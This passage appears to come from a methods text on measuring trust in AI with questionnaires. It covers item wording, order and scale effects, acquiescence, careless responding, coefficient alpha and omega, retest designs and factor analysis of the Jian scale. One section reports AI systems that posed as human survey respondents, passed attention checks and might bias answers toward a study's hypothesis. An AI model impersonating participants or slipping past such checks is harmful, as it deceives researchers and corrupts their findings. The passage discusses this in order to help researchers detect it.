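In a hospital, "the system" might suggest the records software or even the health service. Replacing "system" with "AI" can still leave an item ambiguous. Someone who rates "The AI has integrity" after using a chatbot may be thinking of the chatbot, the company behind it, or artificial intelligence in general. Merwin and colleagues discovered their problem only because they ran a pilot test. Other researchers can do the same by having a few people fill in the questionnaire and then asking them what they were rating.

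## What changes the answers besides trust

Some people in the pilot test of the pointing experiment misread the question and rated the stage instead of the hand. Answers can go wrong in other ways too. Survey researchers describe answering as a series of steps, and guides such as *Evidence-Based Survey Design* use these steps to explain where biases come from. A respondent has to understand the item, recall or form a judgement, fit it to one of the options, and decide whether to report it honestly. Something other than trust can change the number at each step. A larger sample often doesn't help, because many of these errors push most people's answers in the same direction.

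### Items that make no sense for a machine

In 2021 Meia Chita-Tegmark and colleagues asked participants about a non-humanoid robot in a fire evacuation scenario, and let them mark trust items as not applicable to that robot or to robots in general. Participants marked several items this way, including "This robot is principled". In a second study, with a humanoid robot that played games, the frequency of these answers changed, even for items that people had called inapplicable to robots in general. Researchers therefore can't draw up one list of items that suits all machines. "Sincere", for example, may make sense for a chatbot that apologises but not for an evacuation robot.

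Overall trust scores in these studies were robust to "not applicable" answers, but the scores can still mislead. The Jian scale has no such option, so someone who thinks software cannot have integrity must still choose a number for "The AI has integrity". If they choose 1 instead of 5, their average score across the 12 items falls by 0.33 points, and a reader would probably take the 1 as doubt about the AI's honesty.

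If many answers to the moral items are at 1 or the midpoint while the other items show a normal spread, this suggests that some respondents think the moral items don't apply to AI. Researchers can reduce this problem by adding a "does not apply" option and reporting how often people chose it for each item.

Researchers can also ask respondents what they had in mind when they answered. Landesvatter and Bauer (2024), in *How valid are trust survey measures*, added open-ended questions about this to standard survey questions about trust in other people, such as whether "most people can be trusted". In earlier British research, Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith found that respondents who thought of people they knew reported more trust than those who thought of strangers. "AI" is at least as vague as "most people". One respondent may think of a spelling checker and another of a self-driving car,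 and their scores could differ for that reason alone.

### Judgements that depend on earlier questions

Norbert Schwarz argued in a 1999 review that people seldom search their memories thoroughly before they answer. They use whatever comes to mind easily, which depends partly on the earlier questions. In a study he ran with Fritz Strack and Hans-Peter Mai, ratings of life satisfaction and marital satisfaction correlated 0.32 when the question about life came first and 0.67 when the question about marriage came first.

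In another of his experiments, with Herbert Bless, German students who had just thought about a politician in a scandal rated politicians in general as less trustworthy, but other individual politicians as more trustworthy. The students' view of politicians in general included the one in the scandal, while other individuals looked better by comparison. A survey that opens with a question about a notorious AI failure could similarly lower trust in "AI" and raise trust in the chatbot being studied.

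The usual size of such effects is disputed. According to Replication Index, a blog that criticises weak evidence in psychology, Schwarz and Strack cited research on well-being selectively and exaggerated how much context matters. In a 2005 meta-analysis, Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi found that question order had only small effects on reported life satisfaction. In a diary study, more than 1,200 people answered questions for up to 70 days, and an item's position made almost no difference. But context may matter more when people rate a chatbot they have just started using, because they know it far less well than their own lives.

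The order of items in the Jian scale may affect the answers, because the five unfavourable items come first. Participants consider whether the system is deceptive, underhanded and harmful before reading anything good about it. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) tested the scale for bias in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* and found a skew towards positive ratings, although this order might be expected to lower the scores. They also found at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered.

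The wording of the items could produce such a skew whatever their order. Someone with no opinion of a system might mark 4 on all seven favourable items but 1 on all five unfavourable ones, because a machine can hardly be "underhanded". With the unfavourable items reverse-scored, the score is (28 + 40 − 5) / 12 = 5.25, well above the midpoint of 4. Scores can still be low, as they were for the chatbot that said 50 is bigger than 5000. A constant upward bias has little effect on comparisons between two groups that fill in the same questionnaire, unless many answers reach the top of the scale. It is a serious problem when a company announces that users trust its product because the average was above 4.

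The other questionnaires in a study can also influence the answers. McGrath and colleagues had participants rate items such as "My tendency to trust machines is high" before they read a story about an AI system. The participants then filled in the Jian scale, followed by items about whether they would follow the system's recommendation. Someone who has just claimed to trust machines may want to give later answers that agree with that claim, which would strengthen the correlations between the questionnaires.

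The simplest check is to show people the items in different orders and compare the results. Wilson, Srite and Loiacono (2017), in *A Call for Item-ordering Transparency in Online IS Survey Administration*, point out that online software can shuffle the items for each respondent, which removes several sources of bias. Earlier items can still affect later ones, but the effect won't always favour the same items. Researchers can also ask about trust before anything that might remind people of AI's successes or failures.

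### Fitting a judgement to the options

Even the numbers printed beside the options can change the answers. Schwarz and colleagues asked people to rate how successful they had been in life on an eleven-point scale. When the numbers ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a value from 0 to 5. When they ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose one of the equivalent values, −5 to 0. People apparently took 0 on the first scale to mean a lack of success, and −5 on the second to mean outright failure. Similarly, respondents rating "I can trust the AI" could take a 1 to mean either no trust or active distrust, but would be much more likely to read a −3 as distrust. Researchers comparing two studies should therefore check that the options had the same numbers and labels.

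The direction of the scale can also affect answers, since people sometimes favour the options they read first, though the evidence is mixed. According to *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality*, only one earlier study (Yan and Keusch, 2015) had shown a stronger effect among respondents who lacked the knowledge to answer. Many participants who rate an unfamiliar AI also lack that knowledge. Researchers can check whether direction affected the result by showing the options in reverse order to a random half of the sample.

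Agreement bias, or acquiescence, is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Its effect depends on how many items are favourable. Suppose a respondent marks every item one point too high. On the 16-item questionnaire by Larasati and colleagues, where all the items are favourable, the average rises by a full point. On the Jian scale the unfavourable items cancel most of the error:

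(7 × 1 − 5 × 1) / 12 = 0.17 points

Agreement bias no longer cancels out if the researcher reports separate averages for trust and distrust, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend. Both averages then rise by a full point, which can make trust and distrust look less like opposites than they are. The bias is easiest to see in people who agree both that the AI is dependable and that it is deceptive, although a few of them may really hold both views.

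*Who's a yea-sayer* (2022) reports that people who habitually trust others also tend to agree more with questionnaire items, across different communication contexts. If so, a scale with only favourable items may correlate with general trust partly because both reflect a tendency to agree with statements. A statistical correction for this tendency could also remove some real differences in how trusting people are.

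One remedy is to replace agreement items with item-specific questions, which put the attribute in the response options. Instead of rating "The AI is reliable" from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", respondents answer "How reliable is the AI?" on a scale from "not at all reliable" to "extremely reliable". They also no longer have to convert their judgment into a level of agreement, a step that can produce misleading scores. Someone who thinks an AI is extremely reliable might disagree with "The AI is fairly reliable" because the statement is too weak, and the scorer would count the answer as distrust.

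In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (2010), Saris, Revilla and colleagues compared the two formats in representative surveys. They randomly assigned people to formats and used a multitrait-multimethod design, which measures several opinions in several formats. If answers about different topics resemble one another more when the format is the same, some of the resemblance comes from the format. They used this to estimate the quality of the answers, meaning how much of their variation reflects the opinions themselves. Agree/disagree answers had much lower quality than item-specific ones.

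Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice of Response Scales* adds that item-specific questions did better in most of the countries, and that giving agree/disagree questions more than five options did not improve them. Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence* that the American National Election Study has adopted item-specific options for some questions. In *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers*, Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues examined both formats and used interviews to learn how people arrived at their answers. They explain that item-specific questions state the dimension being measured, which agree/disagree questions leave people to work out.

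The Jian scale comes close to the item-specific format because its options run from "not at all" to "extremely". An answer of "extremely" is easy to interpret for "The AI is reliable", but for "The AI's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome" it could mean that harm is very likely or that it would be severe.

Researchers who keep the agree/disagree format can balance favourable items with unfavourable ones, but they should avoid doing so with the word "not". An earlier version of the work by Saris and colleagues, *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005), found that agree/disagree questions containing "not" were less reliable than the others. "The AI is deceptive" is therefore a better item than "The AI is not honest". (Unfavourable items have a drawback of their own, because they can form a separate factor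 in a statistical analysis for reasons that have nothing to do with distrust.)

Balancing favourable and unfavourable items does not correct for people's preference for the ends or the middle of a scale. Two people may have the same modest trust in a chatbot, but one marks 5 on the favourable items and 3 on the unfavourable ones, while the other marks 7 and 1. Once the unfavourable items are reverse-scored, their Jian scores are 5 and 7. These habits differ between countries as well as between people. Researchers can detect them by adding unrelated statements and counting how often each person chooses the ends or the midpoint. Labelling every option in words may help, because it leaves people less freedom to decide what a 7 means.

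### Answers that people adjust

Respondents may misreport their trust to make a good impression, a tendency called social desirability bias. The direction of this bias is hard to predict for AI. A student may hide how much she trusts a chatbot because her university disapproves of it, while a software engineer may exaggerate his trust to avoid seeming old-fashioned. If answers change when people have to give their names or when an interviewer asks the questions aloud, this bias is a likely reason. Anonymous forms reduce it, and so does telling respondents in the introduction that people's views of the system differ.

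People may be polite to a machine when it asks them to rate it. In an experiment that Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney published in 1999, participants gave a computer better ratings when that same computer asked for them than when they answered on another computer or on paper. Evelien Heyselaar did not find this effect when she repeated the experiment with desktop computers in 2023, and suggested that it may occur only with newer technology. Chatbots are newer and also converse with users, so the effect may occur when a chatbot asks "How much do you trust me?" at the end of a conversation. Researchers can avoid this possible bias by putting the trust items on a separate page that has no connection with the chatbot.

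Participants may also guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Guessing is easiest when each person uses and rates two versions of an AI, such as one with explanations and one without. It is harder when each person sees only one version, but some materials still make the expected answer plain. In one story that McGrath and colleagues used, an AI assistant recommends a phone plan with poor reception and too little data, and the customer is stuck with it for six months. Readers of this story gave trust scores 1.9 standard deviations lower than readers of a version in which the plan was good. Many of them may well have trusted the assistant less, but some may have treated the items as a test of whether they had understood the story.

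The best direct evidence suggests that participants guessing a study's hypothesis does less harm than researchers fear, at least in online surveys. In five political experiments with more than 12,000 people, Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson (2019) told some participants the hypothesis, and this made little difference to the results. Even paying people to confirm the hypothesis did not consistently change the results. Guessing may matter more in a laboratory study where the AI's inventor is in the room. Researchers can ask people at the end what they thought the study was about, and check whether the effect is larger among those who guessed correctly.

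### Careless answers in paid online samples

Some participants click an answer without considering the question. Many studies of trust in AI recruit from online panels, which usually pay a fixed sum per survey, so a participant who finishes in half the time doubles their hourly pay. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) links this kind of hurry to the results of experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice uncritically. Nine of the experiments it reviews found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, on problems in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four experiments that did not find the bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. Expertise could explain the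 difference just as well as motivation. But a participant who accepts every recommendation to finish sooner learns little about the AI, so their later trust ratings will not mean much.

An attention check is an item with only one correct answer, such as "Please select 2 for this statement". It catches people who are not reading, though experienced panel members learn to spot such items and then stop reading again. Researchers can also look for signs of carelessness in the answers themselves. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, combined data from six military studies in which people filled in the Jian scale repeatedly. They removed a completed questionnaire if

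- all 12 answers were the same number,
- at least three of the five distrust answers matched at least four of the seven trust answers, or
- the person took less than six seconds, or was far quicker than average.

These rules removed 101 of 604 questionnaires, counting those excluded because they were incomplete or filled in by the researchers' stand-ins for missing participants. Of the 101, 95 came from the only study that used stand-ins, so the total does not measure how common carelessness is.

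The time limit is hard to dispute, since nobody can consider 12 statements in six seconds. The other two rules can remove honest answers. The first removes a viewer who marks 1 throughout because a video gave no reason for either trust or suspicion. The second removes people who are equally trusting and wary, who are the very people needed to study whether trust and distrust can coexist. It is safer to require two or more signs of carelessness before removing someone, to fix the rules before seeing the results, and to report the results with and without the removals. Attention checks should come before participants are split into groups. If a long explanation given to one group bores people and makes them fail a later check, removing them makes the groups no longer comparable.

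Careless answers can weaken the correlations between items, as one would expect of noise, but they can also strengthen them. Jason Huang and colleagues drew attention to this in 2015. Suppose 10% of a sample choose at random from 1 to 7, so that their answers average 4 and have a variance of 4. If the careful respondents average m₁ and m₂ on two items, the covariance in the whole sample (the numerator of the correlation) is

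0.9 × (covariance among careful people) + 0.09 × (m₁ − 4) × (m₂ − 4)

When careful people average 4 on both items, the last term is zero and the random answers only add noise. With a standard deviation of 1.5, a correlation of 0.70 among careful people falls to 0.58. The correlation can rise instead when careful people nearly all reject both items, such as "The AI is deceptive" and "The AI behaves in an underhanded manner". If they average 1.5 on each item with a standard deviation of 0.7, a correlation of 0.20 among them rises to 0.46, because careless people average higher on both items. Someone who saw only the higher correlation would think the items measure the same thing rather well.

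People who choose the same number for every item strengthen the correlations among the favourable items and among the unfavourable ones, but weaken the expected negative correlation between the two sets.

### Answers that a language model wrote

Researchers who rely on attention checks assume that a respondent who reads carefully is a person. In late 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood published tests of an AI system that completed online surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks, and its answers were consistent with the person's age, education and other details. The models available in 2026 are considerably more capable. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported in 2025 that about a third of the human participants they surveyed on one panel had used a language model to help with open-ended questions. Neither result shows how many of the ratings in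 a typical trust study come from AI.

Survey answers written by AI are a bigger problem for studies of trust in AI than for most other studies. People who let an AI fill in their surveys presumably rely on AI more than others do. If a researcher keeps their responses, the trust scores are partly a model's output about AI. If the researcher finds and removes them, the sample loses some of the heaviest users, and average trust may come out too low.

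Language models may also detect an experiment's hypothesis and produce answers that support it. Suppose explanations have no effect on people's trust, but AI wrote 10% of the answers in each group, averaging 6 for the system with explanations and 3 for the system without. The group averages will differ by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points, and with enough participants the researchers will report that explanations raise trust.

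Researchers can look for signs of careless respondents, such as impossibly fast or contradictory answers, but a capable AI model filling in the survey may leave no such signs. James Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that simulated survey answers varied less than real people's. An unusually narrow spread is therefore a reason for suspicion, although whoever runs the model could add variation.

Knowing who the participants are protects against AI-generated answers better than harder attention checks do. Researchers can recruit through organisations that verify identities, or invite people to a laboratory or a supervised video call. If this is too expensive for the whole sample, they can repeat the study with a smaller supervised group and see whether the result holds. They can also ask participants whether they used AI, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay. Consistent answers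 don't show that a person gave them, because a model that imitates a participant well will rate "dependable", "reliable" and "I can trust the AI" almost alike.

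## What a reliability coefficient shows

Papers on trust in AI usually report the consistency of the answers as a single number, coefficient alpha. Merwin and colleagues' alpha was 0.83 for their items about a pointing arm. Alpha estimates how free the scores are from random error, so a high value doesn't by itself show that the questionnaire works.

### True scores and errors

Reliability coefficients rest on the model of classical test theory:

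observed score = true score + error

Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) explain in *Part II* that a person's true score is the average that person would get over hypothetical independent repetitions of the same questionnaire under the same conditions. The error is the difference between one actual score and that average. If the viewer who scored 4.92 on the Jian scale would average 4.80, the error on this occasion was 0.12. Because people remember their answers, nobody can carry out these repetitions, and researchers can only estimate how large the errors tend to be.

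The name "true score" is misleading because the score combines the person's real level of trust with any other influence that recurs every time the person is measured, such as a chatbot's politeness.

Reliability is the share of the variance in a group's scores that is not error:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores = 1 − (variance of errors / variance of observed scores)

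Suppose a questionnaire's scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points (a variance of 1.44) and a reliability of 0.90. Measurement error then makes up 10% of the variance, or 0.144, which gives the errors a standard deviation of about 0.38 points. Most people's scores will fall within 0.75 points of their true scores. That is precise enough to compare large groups, but not to tell whether a user who scores 5.2 trusts the AI more than one who scores 4.9.

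Reliability also depends on how much scores vary among respondents. If radiologists who largely agree about a tool answer the same questionnaire, their scores may have a standard deviation of only 0.6. With the same error variance of 0.144, the reliability is 1 − 0.144/0.36 = 0.60. A researcher who combines viewers of the accurate and inaccurate chatbots will get a higher coefficient than in either group alone, partly because the chatbots were so different.

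### Estimating error from one sitting

Until the 1950s, researchers usually estimated reliability by splitting a questionnaire in half and correlating the two half-scores. Different splits gave different results, and nobody could say which split was best. Lee Cronbach, who later wrote the paper on constructs with Paul Meehl, argued in 1951 that an existing formula solved the problem, and he named it alpha. The formula treats items as substitutes for repetitions. Its standardised version is

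α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. (Software usually prints a version based on covariances, which tends to give similar values when the items have similar variances.) For seven items with an average correlation of 0.69,

α = 7 × 0.69 / (1 + 6 × 0.69) = 4.83 / 5.14 = 0.94

Alpha rises with the number of items even if the items are no more closely related. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, demonstrated this with hypothetical tests, and the formula gives the same pattern:

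| Average correlation | 3 items | 7 items | 12 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Many researchers treat 0.70 as the lowest acceptable alpha. A ten-item scale can reach it even when the items correlate with each other at only 0.19 on average. The threshold also seems to influence what researchers publish. *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach’s Alpha Values at .70* reports that, among more than 180,000 published alphas, more were at 0.70 than justifiable measurement practices could explain. Researchers may drop items until alpha reaches the threshold, or leave studies that miss it unpublished.

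Under the classical model, alpha cannot be higher than reliability, apart from chance variation between samples. The two are equal only if every item reflects differences in true scores to the same extent. Otherwise alpha is too low, sometimes by a lot. Sijtsma and Pfadt give the deliberately absurd example of a score that adds up shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. The three are almost unrelated, so alpha would be near zero. But a second measurement would give nearly the same total, so reliability would be near one.

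*Thanks coefficient alpha, we'll take it from here*, a 2018 tutorial in *Psychological Methods*, objects that alpha often underestimates a measure's reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt see some merit in a cautious estimate, because the people who calculate reliability usually want it to be high.

### One high alpha, two constructs

A high alpha does not show that the items measure one construct. Take an invented questionnaire with six items about an AI's competence and six about its warmth. Items in the same group correlate 0.6 with each other, and items in different groups correlate 0.3. Twelve items make 66 pairs, 30 of them within a group and 36 between groups, so the average correlation is

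r = (30 × 0.6 + 36 × 0.3) / 66 = 28.8 / 66 = 0.436

and

α = 12 × 0.436 / (1 + 11 × 0.436) = 0.90

The combined twelve-item scale has an alpha of 0.90, which is excellent by the usual standards. But the items correlate 0.6 within each group and 0.3 between groups, so the underlying competence and warmth variables correlate only 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. (Dividing corrects for random error, which weakens both correlations in the same proportion.) Many people in such a sample would find the AI competent but cold, or the reverse. The six competence items alone also have an alpha of 0.90, as do the six warmth items, so a researcher couldn't tell from alpha that the combined scale mixes two different variables.

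The number of constructs affects how the relationships between items are distributed, but alpha depends on their average, not their distribution. If all 66 correlations were 0.436, alpha would be the same. Panayides, in *Coefficient Alpha*, found high alphas in real educational data for scales with several dimensions, provided the scales had enough items. So even a very high alpha for the Jian scale could not show whether trust and distrust are one variable or two.

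### Omega

Omega is a coefficient that researchers calculate from a factor analysis. In the simplest case, each item reflects one common factor to a degree called its loading, written λ, and the rest of the item's variance counts as error. For standardised items,

ω = (sum of λ)² / [(sum of λ)² + sum of (1 − λ²)]

For three standardized items with loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, omega is 3.24 / (3.24 + 1.74) = 0.65, where 3.24 is the square of the summed loadings and 1.74 is the total error variance. Alpha for the same items is lower, at 0.60, because it is exact only when all items reflect the factor equally. The gap is usually smaller when the loadings are similar.

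Omega's main assumption is that the factor model is right. If the researcher fits one factor to the competence and warmth items, omega will also be high, and like alpha it won't show whether the two groups of items belong together. Hierarchical omega, a variant, counts only the variance that comes from what all the items share. In the example, alpha is 0.90, but this shared part accounts for only 62% of the variance in total scores, if it is equally strong in both groups. Montoro-Pérez (2026) advised researchers not to report one coefficient for a whole instrument unless they have shown that it has a single dimension or a higher-order factor, meaning a broader factor behind its parts.

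Using omega also changes the meaning of "reliability." Sijtsma and Pfadt point out that omega is the share of variance a factor model accounts for, which may differ from the share that would repeat if people answered again.

### Asking the same people again

Science Education Research's *Why write about Cronbach's alpha?* points out that alpha doesn't show whether repeating a measurement later would give much the same result, which is what researchers more often mean by "reliability". This is because people answer all the items in one sitting. If someone in a bad mood marks every item a point lower, the answers remain perfectly consistent with one another.

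The direct method is to give people the questionnaire twice and correlate their scores. This gives test-retest reliability. It assumes that people's true scores haven't changed in between and that their first answers don't influence their second. It is hard to satisfy both assumptions. Larasati and colleagues left 30 minutes to an hour between sittings, which allows little real change, but people can still remember many of their 16 answers. After three months they would have forgotten their answers, but they might also have changed their minds.

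Calibrated trust in an AI should change over a month of use, because the user sees the AI succeed and fail and the company may replace the model behind it. A test-retest correlation of 0.60 could then come from a noisy questionnaire or from users who adjusted their trust to what they saw. An update that raised everyone's trust by one point would not affect the correlation, which depends on people's relative positions. But updates rarely affect everyone alike, since a programmer may notice a great improvement that someone who only asks for recipes never sees.

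One solution is to keep the object fixed. Researchers could show people the same recording of a chatbot twice, some weeks apart, though the result would apply to impressions of a recording and not to trust built up through use. Another is to ask three times. If the questionnaire is equally reliable each time, and changes in the second interval don't depend on changes in the first, then

reliability = (correlation of rounds 1 and 2) × (correlation of rounds 2 and 3) / (correlation of rounds 1 and 3)

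If trust scores correlate at 0.72 between the first and second rounds, 0.72 between the second and third, and 0.65 between the first and third, this method gives a reliability of 0.80. A researcher with only two rounds would have reported 0.72 and mistaken some real changes in trust for measurement error. The method fails if the second change in trust partly reverses the first, for example when an update impresses people and the novelty then wears off.

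### Items that repeat each other

An easy way to raise alpha is to ask nearly the same question twice. Suppose five items all correlate 0.4 with one another, so that alpha is 0.77. Adding a sixth item that also correlates 0.4 with the rest raises alpha to 0.80. If the sixth item is instead a near-copy of one of the five, correlating 0.9 with the original and 0.4 with the others, alpha rises to 0.82, even though the copy adds almost no new information about the person. Five near-copies of a single item, all correlating 0.9 with one another, would have an alpha of 0.98.

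A recent trust study has a pair of this kind. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 adults in the United States debate with a chatbot presented as either American or Chinese, though the model was the same in both cases. Before the debate, participants filled in an 11-item trust questionnaire with two parts, "human-like trust" (benevolence and integrity) and "functionality trust" (competence). Two of the benevolence items were that the chatbot "likely cares about our well-being" and that it was "likely sincerely concerned" about addressing users' problems.

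Answers to these two items were more alike than the common factor could explain. Liu and colleagues attributed this to overlapping meaning and sentence structure, and their factor analysis fitted the data much better once they allowed for it. Alpha for human-like trust was 0.94, but alpha doesn't adjust for this overlap. Liu and colleagues don't report alpha with one of the two items removed, so we can't tell how much the overlap raised it. Given the arithmetic above, one pair in a longer list probably raised it only a little. Overlap matters far more when most of the items paraphrase one another.

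Psychometricians disagree about how to describe the effect of overlapping items on alpha. Some say that such items have correlated errors, and that alpha can then exceed the true reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt reply that the classical model does not allow correlated errors, so the proof that alpha is a lower bound on reliability still stands. Both sides can be right about items that are near-copies of each other. The effect of their shared wording may well repeat every time people answer, in which case the classical model counts it as true score even though it isn't trust.

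The experiment's results are more informative than its alphas. People reported less human-like trust in the chatbot labelled "Chinese" (by 0.26 standard deviations), but functionality trust did not differ. A single average over all 11 items would have obscured this difference between the two parts.

### Questionnaires about nothing

In 2017 Andrew Maul tested whether the standard checks would reject questionnaires with no meaningful content, using workers recruited on Mechanical Turk. One questionnaire adapted a scale about whether people can change their intelligence, replacing "intelligence" with "gavagai", a word that refers to nothing. Another had eight items of scrambled Latin placeholder text, and a third had identical items with no content at all. The answers still produced high reliability estimates and fitted a single factor, and the scores correlated with other measures. Maul concluded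 that researchers should expect such results from survey answers by default and not treat them as evidence of validity. He thought the checks sometimes expose bad questionnaires but can't be relied on to do so.

Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, agree with much of his advice but dispute the demonstration. They doubt that the gavagai items measured nothing. Each respondent may have substituted some personality attribute for the unknown word and answered sincerely about whether people can change it. Or respondents may have picked a first answer at random and repeated it to be consistent. In either case the answers would correlate, because the items were interchangeable. They cite the term "bloated specific", which the psychologist Raymond Cattell used for a set of items that all repeat the same question.

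Rhemtulla and colleagues also think Maul exaggerates how easily questionnaires pass the statistical checks. Researchers with meaningful items usually have to test, reword and discard many of them before the statistics look good. Rhemtulla and colleagues would have found it much more damning if items picked at random from different existing scales had done as well. In their view, the statistics were never meant to test whether the items have the right content, because researchers are supposed to have made sure of that already.

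This explains Maul's results well, but it also suggests a problem for trust research. If people can privately decide what "gavagai" means and then answer consistently, they can do the same with "trust" or "the AI". Alpha will then be high even if respondents have quite different systems in mind. Rhemtulla and colleagues recommend that researchers study how people arrive at their answers and add behavioural measures to self-reports.

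Other replies concern the purpose of validation. *Likert or Not, Survey (In)validation Requires Explicit Theories and True Grit* strongly supports Maul's message but questions how he demonstrates it. In *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined*, Torres Irribarra (2017) objects to discussing whether an attribute exists while ignoring the instrument's intended use. Messick's account of validity supports this objection because it covers the actions people base on a score.

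### Correlations that come from the wording

Maul's respondents had no meaning to guide their answers. In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) examined how well the meaning of items alone can explain the correlations between them. Somebody who marks "Today is Monday" as very true will mark "Tomorrow is Tuesday" the same way, and they suspected that many survey items are linked like this, but more weakly. They used two computer methods to score how similar each pair of items was in meaning. One method learned from newspaper, business and press-release texts which words appear in similar contexts. With a general-purpose collection of texts, a method of this type gives "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" a similarity of 0.80, although the sentences share no words. The other method used a dictionary-like database. Arnulf and colleagues then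 calculated how much of the variation in the correlations between items the similarity scores could explain.

| Survey | People | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, at a financial company | 1,649 | 79% |
| Leadership, motivation and work outcomes, at a research agency | 255 | 53% |
| Several leadership and motivation scales, in the armed forces | 981 | 47% |
| Personality test, among business students | 5,332 | 0.4% |

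Researchers have calculated alphas from the wording of questionnaire items alone, using similarity scores instead of people's answers. For a leadership scale about rewards, this method gave an alpha of 0.82, close to the 0.83 calculated from answers. The match was worse for a scale about passive managers, where the method gave 0.83 and the answers gave 0.60.

For the financial company, Arnulf and colleagues used theories of leadership to decide which similarity scores should be negative, because the computer methods could not tell "It is raining" from "It is not raining". About a quarter of the 990 correlations were negative, so getting their signs right must have improved the result a great deal. Arnulf and colleagues also fitted the regression to the same correlations it was supposed to explain. Their abstract gives higher figures, of up to 86%, but these depend on information about which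 scale each item belonged to, and therefore about how the researchers had designed the survey.

Answers can still reflect an attitude when the correlation between them is predictable from the wording. A person who trusts a chatbot will rate it as both dependable and reliable, partly because the words have similar meanings. *Culture Blind Leadership Research*, a later paper on the same theory, states that its claim is about relationships between items, not about whether people give high or low ratings. A researcher could predict from the wording that ratings of "dependable" and "reliable" will go together, but not that viewers of the inaccurate chatbot will rate it low on both.

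A follow-up, *Respondent Robotics*, deleted between 20% and 95% of the real answers in a survey and filled the gaps using an algorithm that drew on the items' wording. Total scores, alphas and factor structures stayed close to the originals even when 86% of the answers were simulated. The same algorithm failed without the wording.

The personality test used varied items, and the alphas from people's answers were still 0.94 or higher, so consistent answers don't require near-synonyms. But most trust questionnaires are probably more like the leadership surveys, with several close synonyms for "reliable". Similar wording is most misleading when researchers correlate two questionnaires. Answers to "I can rely on the system" in a trust scale and "I would rely on its advice" in a scale of intentions will correlate mainly because the two sentences have similar meanings.

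### When alpha is the only evidence

A good alpha is weak evidence that a questionnaire would pass other checks. Ian Hussey and Sean Hughes, in *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology*, analysed 26 scales with data from 144,496 experimental sessions. They found that 88% of the scales looked good on internal consistency alone, but only 4% did when they also required stable scores on retesting, the expected factor structure, and items that worked alike across age and gender groups. Replication Index's *Hidden invalidity of personality measures* (2019) calls their conclusions false because they didn't examine whether scores agree with other measures of the same trait and differ from measures of other traits. That is a fair objection to calling the scales invalid, but it doesn't make alpha more informative, because alpha doesn't test those relationships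 either.

A trust study that reports an alpha of 0.94 and nothing else has shown that its participants answered the items consistently. If the errors on different items were unrelated, it has also shown that random error accounts for little of the difference between people's scores. This helps because, with an alpha of 0.40, noise alone might explain a failure to find any effect of explanations on trust, and correlations between trust and reliance would be too low unless the researchers corrected them for unreliability.

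The study has not shown that the items reflect a single construct, or that the construct is trust rather than general liking. It also has no evidence on whether the same people would give similar answers a week later. The high coefficient may be partly due to paraphrased items, or to participants who marked the same number for every item on a page of favourable statements. Researchers can rule out some of these possibilities with little extra work by publishing the correlations between all the items. In the invented questionnaire about competence and warmth, anyone who looked at the 66 correlations would see that the items form two groups of six.

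## Testing whether the items measure trust

Factor analysis tests how many underlying variables, called factors, are needed to explain the correlations among a questionnaire's items. Items that correlate in two groups, for example, suggest two factors. Researchers can then check whether the scores agree with other measures of trust, and whether they differ between groups of people whose trust ought to differ. Several teams have run such tests on the Jian scale, and they largely agree about the statistics but not about how to score the scale.

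### How factor analysis works

Wright and colleagues printed all 66 correlations among the Jian items, from 503 questionnaires that 91 people filled in during the military studies. With the five unfavourable items reversed, the correlations average

- 0.76 between two favourable items,
- 0.64 between two unfavourable items, and
- 0.41 between a favourable item and an unfavourable one.

In a one-factor model, a single variable influences all 12 answers. An item's loading is its correlation with that variable, and the correlation between two items should equal the product of their loadings. The favourable items correlate 0.76 with one another, so their loadings should be about √0.76 = 0.87. The unfavourable items correlate 0.64, so theirs should be about √0.64 = 0.80. A favourable and an unfavourable item should then correlate 0.87 × 0.80 = 0.70, but they actually correlate 0.41. Lowering the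 loadings to fit these mixed pairs would make the model fit the other pairs worse.

A two-factor model gives each group of items its own factor and lets the two factors correlate. The predicted correlation between one item from each group is then 0.87 × 0.80 × the correlation between the factors, or 0.41 if the factors correlate 0.59. Wright and colleagues estimated the correlation between the factors at 0.56, using software that worked from the individual item correlations instead of these averages. The factors would correlate 1 if all 12 items reflected the same variable.

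This analysis was exploratory, meaning that the software searched for any pattern in the responses, rather than confirmatory. With either method, researchers, not the software, name the factors "trust" and "distrust" after reading the items. Maul's meaningless items also fitted a single factor, so a good fit is no evidence that the name is right.

### Measuring how badly a model fits

No simple model reproduces every correlation exactly. A statistic called chi-square (χ²) measures the total discrepancy, but it grows with the sample, so in a large study it rejects almost any model. Researchers therefore rely on indices that adjust for this. The one that causes most trouble for the Jian scale is the RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation):

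RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

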